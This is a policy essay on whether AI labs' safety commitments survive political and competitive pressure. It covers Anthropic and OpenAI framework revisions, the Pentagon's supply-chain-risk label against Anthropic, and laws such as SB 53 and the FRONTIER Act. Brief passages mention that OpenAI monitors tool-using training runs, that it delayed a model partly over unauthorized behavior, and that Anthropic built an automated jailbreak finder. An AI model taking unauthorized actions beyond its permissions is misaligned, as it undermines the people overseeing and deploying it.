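Google's new principles, Anthropic's missing page and OpenAI's revised framework all came within three months of Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, which convinced many people that Chinese developers had nearly caught up. Timing alone therefore can't show how much the change of government influenced the labs and how much Chinese competition did.

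Labs also revise their policies so often that some revisions will follow an election by chance. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times in about 38 months. If the dates were random, the chance that at least one would fall in the three months after the inauguration would be 1 − (1 − 3/38)⁸, or about 48%. One revision did fall in that period, on 31 March 2025, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to design the tests for each new level of danger before building models at the level below.

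What the labs removed is better evidence of their motives than the timing. A lab that wanted to please the administration would first remove whatever the administration disliked, such as Biden's name or work related to misinformation, while a lab worried about rivals would first remove whatever might delay a release. By this test, politics explains little more than the removal of Anthropic's page and perhaps of OpenAI's persuasion category. Competition explains the clause about rivals and, together with the difficulty of the safeguards, most of what Anthropic gave up in 2026.

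Politics also matters less directly, because all the arguments about rivals depend on the assumption that no government will make every lab pause at the same point. If Congress had passed a law requiring that, Anthropic would not have needed an escape clause. Trump's election made such a law less likely, but it was already unlikely, so the election is only partly to blame.

### Stricter practice in 2026

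If labs loosened their commitments partly because the government had lost interest, they should have tightened them when it regained interest. The Trump administration began to worry about powerful models in the spring of 2026. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved one customer at a time.

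OpenAI's biggest changes came in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also begun to monitor all training runs and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, not just those it considered riskiest. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

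OpenAI estimates that monitoring an activity takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. The company attributed these measures to the breach at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be extremely good at hacking, and it did not mention the government.

That account is believable because OpenAI's changes don't match what the government wanted. The June order and the request about GPT-5.6 both concerned the release of finished models, whereas OpenAI mostly changed how it trains them. The Hugging Face breach had shown that a model could do damage before anyone released it. The dates also fit, because OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and published its new measures 11 days later.

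An old commitment also worked as intended here. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed Astra at that level, a first for the company's models. Karnofsky had predicted in February that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Two weeks may not count as significant, and OpenAI would have had to respond to the breach in some way even without a framework. Still, OpenAI did slow down alone, and a written threshold helped it decide when.

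OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that this was a day before AI executives were due to meet Trump. The timing makes the delay look like a gesture, but OpenAI may not have chosen the date, since the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence at tasks against unauthorized behavior.

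### Promises that labs have not restored

Labs have been slower to put this caution into writing. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising its framework. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is weaker than a promise to do so, and OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the requirement.

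Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which does not commit it to pausing. Later that month it made outside review of its Risk Reports easier to obtain. In July it promised to disclose when it has cut material from the public version of a report, but it also stopped showing the complete version to all staff with regular clearance. Instead, at least 200 employees must see it. None of the four revisions restored the promise to pause.

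Anthropic has at least taken its non-binding goals seriously. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months before its target date. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's bug bounty, which pays people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had set a fairly precise test in advance. It had also set the goal in February, before the administration changed its mind about safety.

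On 30 November, Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco. This was narrower than the old commitment, which also covered training. The election may have played some part, as Amodei announced the pause in an essay that proposed legislation to the incoming Congress. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) gives another possible motive: mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been Anthropic's closest allies.

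Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Investors apparently did not expect the pause to cost much, which is weak evidence against the theory that labs break such promises because pausing is expensive. They may have taken the pause as a sign that Anthropic had built something remarkable, or expected it to be short. This was only one day's trading, but if investors react this way again, labs will find it harder to argue that they cannot afford to pause.

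The policy that Anthropic lists as current predates the pause, so the company could end the pause without breaking any written promise to keep it. According to an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants all leading labs to stop at common thresholds until they can show that their safeguards work. It argues, as Anthropic did in February, that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Both companies have become more willing to slow down, but neither has promised to do so regardless of what its rivals do.

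Anthropic may soon have to be more specific about how fast AI development should proceed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a new policy framework on the subject. The framework is due within two weeks of the new Congress convening.

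## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its models, and punished the company when it refused. A government that loses interest in safety usually still leaves labs free to keep their own commitments.

The limits came from Anthropic's usage policy, which governs how customers may use the company's Claude models. This policy is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks. The two are easy to confuse because version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum about its usage policy.

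### From contract to ultimatum

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, when Biden was president. In July 2025 Trump's Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it prohibited for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

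The two limits remained in force after a change of president, and the new administration signed a large contract with them in place. The pressure to remove them came later, from within the same administration.

In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services.

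Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to the department, writing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, Hegseth would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin points out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

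Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department up to six months to do so. Hegseth then ordered the label and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the label, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said the two sides were "very close here".

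### What the label does

The department used two statutes against Anthropic. Congress created the powers in them mainly to stop hostile governments and other adversaries from sabotaging military technology. One statute, known as section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The department's notice under the 2018 act, which Anthropic (2026) quotes in its petition to the court of appeals, took effect immediately and lasts until the secretary changes or ends it in writing.

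Hegseth had announced a much broader restriction than section 3252 allows. In court, the government said that the legal effect of a designation under that section was to exclude Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts for national security systems. A company that sold software to the Pentagon could therefore have kept using Claude for its other customers.

More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned defense contractors that their customers might tell them to stop using Anthropic's products on covered contracts.

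Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing the government and so had reason to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the figures.

### Two courts disagree

The two statutes have different routes for judicial review, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 label. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the court of appeals in Washington, refused to suspend the label imposed under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against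 interfering with military procurement during a war.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what section 3252 permits.

Much of the ruling depends on how Claude works. Once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's only remaining argument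 was its distrust of Anthropic, which the department's memo had linked to the company's statements in the press.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

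Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. But the judges disagreed about how much evidence the government needs. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested at a hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the vendor might together be enough. Every frontier model is unpredictable, so on this reasoning a lab's exposure to such a designation depends largely on whether officials trust it.

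Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is right, but the Pentagon didn't need the label to stop relying on Anthropic, because Lin's orders had left it free to choose another supplier.

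### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals are some evidence, but they don't show how many similar requests the court turned down. No decision had been reported by early December.

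For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Contractors can still use it for other customers, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with most of the other agencies that had cut it off.

The department has been replacing Claude. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Anthropic therefore probably wouldn't regain the contract by winning the appeal, though a win would clear its name and reassure its customers.

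A new defense secretary could end the label with a letter, as easily as a president can undo an executive order. Its future may depend more on the 2028 election than on the courts.

### Who should set the limits

The department's main argument is democratic accountability, since voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, while no one elected Anthropic. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Officials also argued that the limits were unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

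Michael also said that in a negotiating meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the department was right to refuse, since no commander should have to phone a supplier during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

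Anthropic replies that a company may choose what it sells. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. On this view, declining to supply a product for two purposes doesn't veto military action, because the military can buy from someone else.

Switching took the department more than six months, so this reply understates Anthropic's influence. Even so, the democratic argument justifies changing suppliers but not punishing the old one. If officials thought they could not do without Claude, they could have used the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened. That would at least have forced the government to defend in court its claim that it needed Claude without limits.

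### What rival labs accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost a customer that OpenAI was gaining.

The other labs had already worked with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Because Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" term in every AI contract, the newer agreements with Anthropic's rivals presumably contain it.

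How much a contract for all lawful uses differs from Anthropic's terms depends on the law at the time. If officials are right that current rules already cover both uses, the two kinds of contract rule out much the same conduct today. But if a later defense secretary loosened the policy on autonomous weapons, a contract for all lawful uses would allow the newly permitted weapons at once, while under Anthropic's terms the department would still need the company's agreement.

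A technical safeguard, such as a filter that refuses certain requests, could narrow this gap only if it also blocked uses that the contract permits, and the department would have little reason to tolerate that. So the terms probably differ in substance. The difference matters most after a change of government, because a promise to allow any lawful use lets the next administration decide what the promise means.

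### Why Anthropic kept these limits

Refusing cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and put billions of dollars of other revenue at risk. The simple model of time inconsistency would have predicted that the company would give in. Either Anthropic's leaders valued the limits for their own sake, or they thought giving in would do the company more harm through lost staff, customers and trust. The public ultimatum made the second explanation more plausible, because any concession after 24 February would have looked like surrender.

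Several things made the limits easier to defend. They were narrow, since Anthropic had already offered to drop most of its other restrictions, and everyone could see whether the limits were still in the contract. Most of the company's revenue evidently came from elsewhere. Lin's early injunction prevented much of the damage, but it doesn't explain the original decision, which Anthropic made before it knew whether a court would help. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology, since the NSA was using Mythos and the company kept its federal testing agreement.

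Anthropic's commitment to keeping its limits in the contract lasted, but it may have protected very few people. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the department to avoid the uses they forbade. Now that the department is using other models, Anthropic's limits no longer restrain it at all.

Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence of what its rivals would do under similar pressure. Google and OpenAI had already dropped their own bans, so neither had the same promise to defend. Employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so staff at different labs may hold similar views even when their employers act very differently.

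The refusal is also no guide to whether Anthropic will keep its other promises. It gave up its promise to pause in the same week that it defended its usage policy. Losing a military customer costs a lab money but does not stop it from building its next model. A pause could let competitors overtake it, so a lab that will give up revenue for a principle may still be unwilling to pause.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes such a refusal riskier for any lab that sells to the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. If the ruling stands, a lab might decide that never stating a limit is safer than having to defend one.

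## Laws, contracts and company structures that could make commitments last

A law can require a lab to disclose its limits. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and the European Union have passed similar laws, and labs can also bind themselves through contracts and company structures. These measures differ in who can undo them, how fast and with what consequences, and few have yet been through a change of control.

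### Laws that require a safety framework

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and review it every year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

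The act makes it illegal for a company to ignore its published framework but does not say how strict the framework must be. A company could replace a promise to pause with a much weaker one and still comply, as long as it published its reasons and followed the new version.

In February 2026, The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed Anthropic's missing web page, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Vague wording helps a company in a dispute like this, because the act holds the company only to what it wrote.

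New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The same party stayed in power, but before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, its strictest provision, and brought the act close to California's. The amendments also cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

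The EU's AI Act covers more models because it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that leaves the code still has to obey the act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

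The AI Act has already been through one election. The outgoing European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and voters chose a new Parliament that June. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. It did not propose changing the duties of developers of the most powerful models. California's act will go through its first change of governor in January 2027, when Gavin Newsom leaves office. All three laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record.

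### A legal framework and a voluntary one

OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two frameworks, one to satisfy the law and one that sets out their own policy. Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before California's act took effect. OpenAI (2026) published its own on 28 May and said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

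The split makes sense for a company, since breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a fine. It also gives the company a reason to put its boldest promises in the voluntary document and word the legal one loosely. OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is loosely worded in many places. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for advice. The framework defines tiers of danger for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but does not list the safeguards each tier requires. OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but decides for itself what is acceptable.

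The legal document is stricter about competition than the voluntary one, though. It has no equivalent of the clause that lets OpenAI relax its Preparedness Framework when a rival releases a dangerous system. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release of a dangerous model doesn't make OpenAI's own model look any safer.

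OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, but its legal framework now covers the subject because the EU code requires signers to consider harmful manipulation. No US president can remove this commitment, but it is weak because OpenAI has set no tiers for the risk, calls its approach exploratory, and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

Much of what labs have promised still falls outside these laws. OpenAI's legal framework applies to models it has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally. The controls on training that the company adopted in August 2026 are therefore largely voluntary. Anthropic's pause on new releases and its dated safety goals are also largely voluntary. Labs and governments most need to know whether promises like these will last, because the promises concern what a lab does before anyone outside it can use a model.

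### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can preempt California's and New York's acts at once, and Republicans tried twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. In May the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ban's original text, quoted in Axios (2025), covered any state law that regulated AI models or systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove the ban.

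The White House then tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported on 2 December that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that an executive order was under consideration again, and Trump signed one on 11 December, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order cannot override a state law by itself, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to act.

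State laws therefore survived a president who opposed them and whose party controlled both chambers. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that both attempts failed because they offered no meaningful federal standard in return. The next proposal supports this argument, since Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had defended the 2025 ban, joined Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that paired federal rules with preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption was again the most disputed part, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

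In July the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers a narrower range of state laws but would preempt them with no end date.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill is the most likely starting point for a federal law, since LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. One of them, the Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that the bill was imperfect but that Congress needed one it could pass.

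The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would sort developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations into tiers by size. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. This goes further than California's act because an outsider would assess the framework itself as well as the company's compliance with it.

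The penalties are also much larger. Consider a lab that earns $20 billion a year and commits one violation:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of the lab's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | 0.005% or 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million (3% of revenue) | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act | $365 million, if the violation lasts a year | 1.8% |

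This lab earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so California's fine alone would not stop it from breaking a promise that was delaying an important model. A court case might embarrass it, though.

Several features would help the FRONTIER Act survive a change of president. The officer in charge, a new under secretary of commerce, could change the rules only after public comment. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan explains that state attorneys general could opt in and seek the penalties. If a president elected in 2028 told the Justice Department to stop enforcing the law, California's attorney general could still opt in and seek penalties.

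But the bill gives whoever is in office a lot of discretion. It treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An administration that expects AI to cure cancer or win a race with China could accept a great deal of risk under that test. The commerce secretary also appoints the under secretary, so within weeks a new administration could install someone who would apply the test leniently.

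The secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on those grounds. These rules would protect labs from improvised bans, but not from a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, where the stated reason was distrust of a supplier.

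### Problems with the bill's preemption clause

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. California's act would survive if "new" means obligations that states create after the bill passes, but much of it could fall if "new" means obligations that go beyond the federal ones. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors presumably mean to preempt existing laws, but a court might decide that the text does not.

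Preemption would begin when the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. If the preemption clause covers California's act, months could pass in which no American law required a lab to follow a framework. A later Congress could make that gap permanent by repealing the federal duties and leaving preemption in place.

The FRONTIER Act is far from passing. As of early September, LegiScan had recorded no step after the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in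 early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The midterms could put Trahan's Democrats in charge of the House instead of Obernolte's Republicans. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard. Democrats have less reason than Republicans to give up state laws, so they might demand stricter duties in return for preemption. Trump would still have to sign any such bill.

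### Contracts and liability for broken promises

A contract binds both sides until it ends or they agree to change it. California's agreements with carmakers outlasted the federal rules they replaced, though some truck makers later went to court to escape theirs. Anthropic's limits on military use also survived a change of president while they were in a contract. But the customer could leave, and a contract gives the public little protection if only the seller wants to keep it.

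States may be the most useful customers for making safety commitments last. The FRONTIER Act would leave them free to set rules for the AI systems they buy. A state could require a lab to keep certain safeguards as a condition of sale, even if it could no longer require them of every developer. The lab could still decline the contract, so this works only if the contract is worth more than the safeguards cost.

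Labs could also put promises in their contracts with business customers, such as advance notice before they weaken a safeguard. A bank or hospital that relied on the promise could sue for its losses. A change of government would not affect that right, but customers would probably enforce only the promises that mattered to them. A bank has a reason to sue if a model leaks its data, but much less reason to sue over a missed test for biological weapons risks.

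Companies can also face liability for misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices, and investors can sue over false statements that affect the value of their shares. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so its statements about safety will matter more under securities law.

This liability covers statements that were false or misleading when the company made them. A lab that sincerely promises to pause and openly changes its mind two years later has usually deceived nobody. The law works better against a lab that says it runs a test and doesn't. FTC enforcement also depends partly on who is president, although private lawsuits do not.

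Liability can also lead companies to promise less. Lawyers who fear a lawsuit will prefer "we may consult outside experts" to "we will". If governments rely on liability without also requiring labs to publish specific promises, they may get statements that are accurate but too vague to be useful.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can give power over its commitments to people who don't profit from breaking them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. According to Fortune's account of the October 2026 share filing, this power has no end date but can be amended.

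In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, the power to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and regular briefings. These changes help because trustees who depend on management for information can't supervise it well. But Anthropic put them in its voluntary safety policy, which the board can revise, so they are much easier to remove than the trust's power to elect directors.

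Under the filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold, through a company they own together, one share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the trust elects. They keep the share until fewer than three of them have been left in that company for 90 days. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the co-founders, whether to end a costly safety commitment or to save one.

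No election can change who sits on the trust, so it is better protected from politics than any government agency. It is less clear that the trust protects particular promises. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, its policy already called for consulting the trust on revisions. The trustees may have agreed with the change, for the reasons Holden Karnofsky gave. If they did, the trust worked as designed, and anyone who expected it to preserve the old promise misunderstood its purpose. A body that chooses directors can keep a company's aims stable even when its policies change.

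The harder test will come when the trust and the founders disagree about something expensive. That has not happened in public.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

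An international pledge is more durable than a promise to the White House in one respect, since no single election can remove all the governments that received it. The signers can still ignore it without legal penalty. Its first test comes in April 2027, when France elects a new president. Emmanuel Macron, who sponsored the call, cannot run again. If his successor takes no interest, the other signers will have to decide whether to continue without the host.

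### Why commitments should sometimes be easy to change

Making a commitment last is useful only if the commitment is a good one, and rules about a new technology often are not. Anthropic's first safety policy, for example, required tests to include a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a model had been scaled up sixfold. A year later, the company admitted that it could not make such predictions with confidence. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed tests were worse, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. If the original rules had been law, the company might have had to keep running rushed tests to establish a margin it could not measure with confidence.

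The sixfold margin does seem to have been a mistake, although a lab will naturally describe an inconvenient rule as a technical mistake, and Anthropic has loosened several rules just before they would have applied. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change rules that constrain them.

The second objection is that officials who insulate their policies take some choice away from voters. If voters elect a government that wants different AI rules, that government should be able to make them. This objection has little force against an ordinary statute, since a later majority can repeal it. It is stronger against long contracts signed in the last weeks of an administration, and against federal preemption with no end date, which would stop voters in all 50 states from choosing stricter rules through their own legislatures.

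Third, a fixed rule can become outdated as the technology changes, even if it was right at first. Suppose a dangerous model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that figure every year. In two years an equally dangerous model would need only 0.75 × 10²⁶, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would no longer cover it. The FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to consider such improvements when setting the threshold, but allows only increases. A lenient administration could therefore raise the threshold enough to exempt most labs, but a strict one could not lower it below the number Congress chose.

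### Allowing change without inviting retreat

These objections are good reasons to plan for revision, but they don't justify letting a lab or a president abandon a commitment at will. Drafters have several ways to allow revision without allowing that.

Scheduled reviews set a known date for correcting mistakes. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the rules for frameworks every year and the thresholds every two years. OpenAI promises to assess its legal framework at least once every 12 months. Fixed review dates also make it easier to notice changes made at suspicious times, such as the week before a release.

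Drafters should be careful with expiry dates. If a duty expires, its opponents can win by doing nothing, which is much easier than passing a repeal. A clause preempting state laws is a better candidate for expiry. If Congress passed a three-year preemption clause in mid-2027, it would lapse in mid-2030 unless the president and Congress elected in 2028 renewed it. By then they would know whether the federal rules had worked well.

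California's act and the FRONTIER Act both require labs to publish their reasons for material changes, which helps outsiders judge those changes. But both give labs 30 days after a change to publish the reasons, and by then a lab could have released a model that the old rule would have delayed.

Requiring labs to give notice before weakening a safety rule would prevent them from relaxing it just before a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. With 90 days' notice, the change would have taken effect on 12 August, so Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, delay the model or openly break its commitment. The company could still have made its technical case for the change, and outside experts would have had time to respond.

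The notice period should apply only to changes that weaken the rules, since a lab that discovers a danger must be able to tighten its safeguards at once. Whether a revision weakens the rules is hard to judge when it removes one duty and adds another, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did. The simplest solution is to require notice whenever a company removes a duty, regardless of what it adds.

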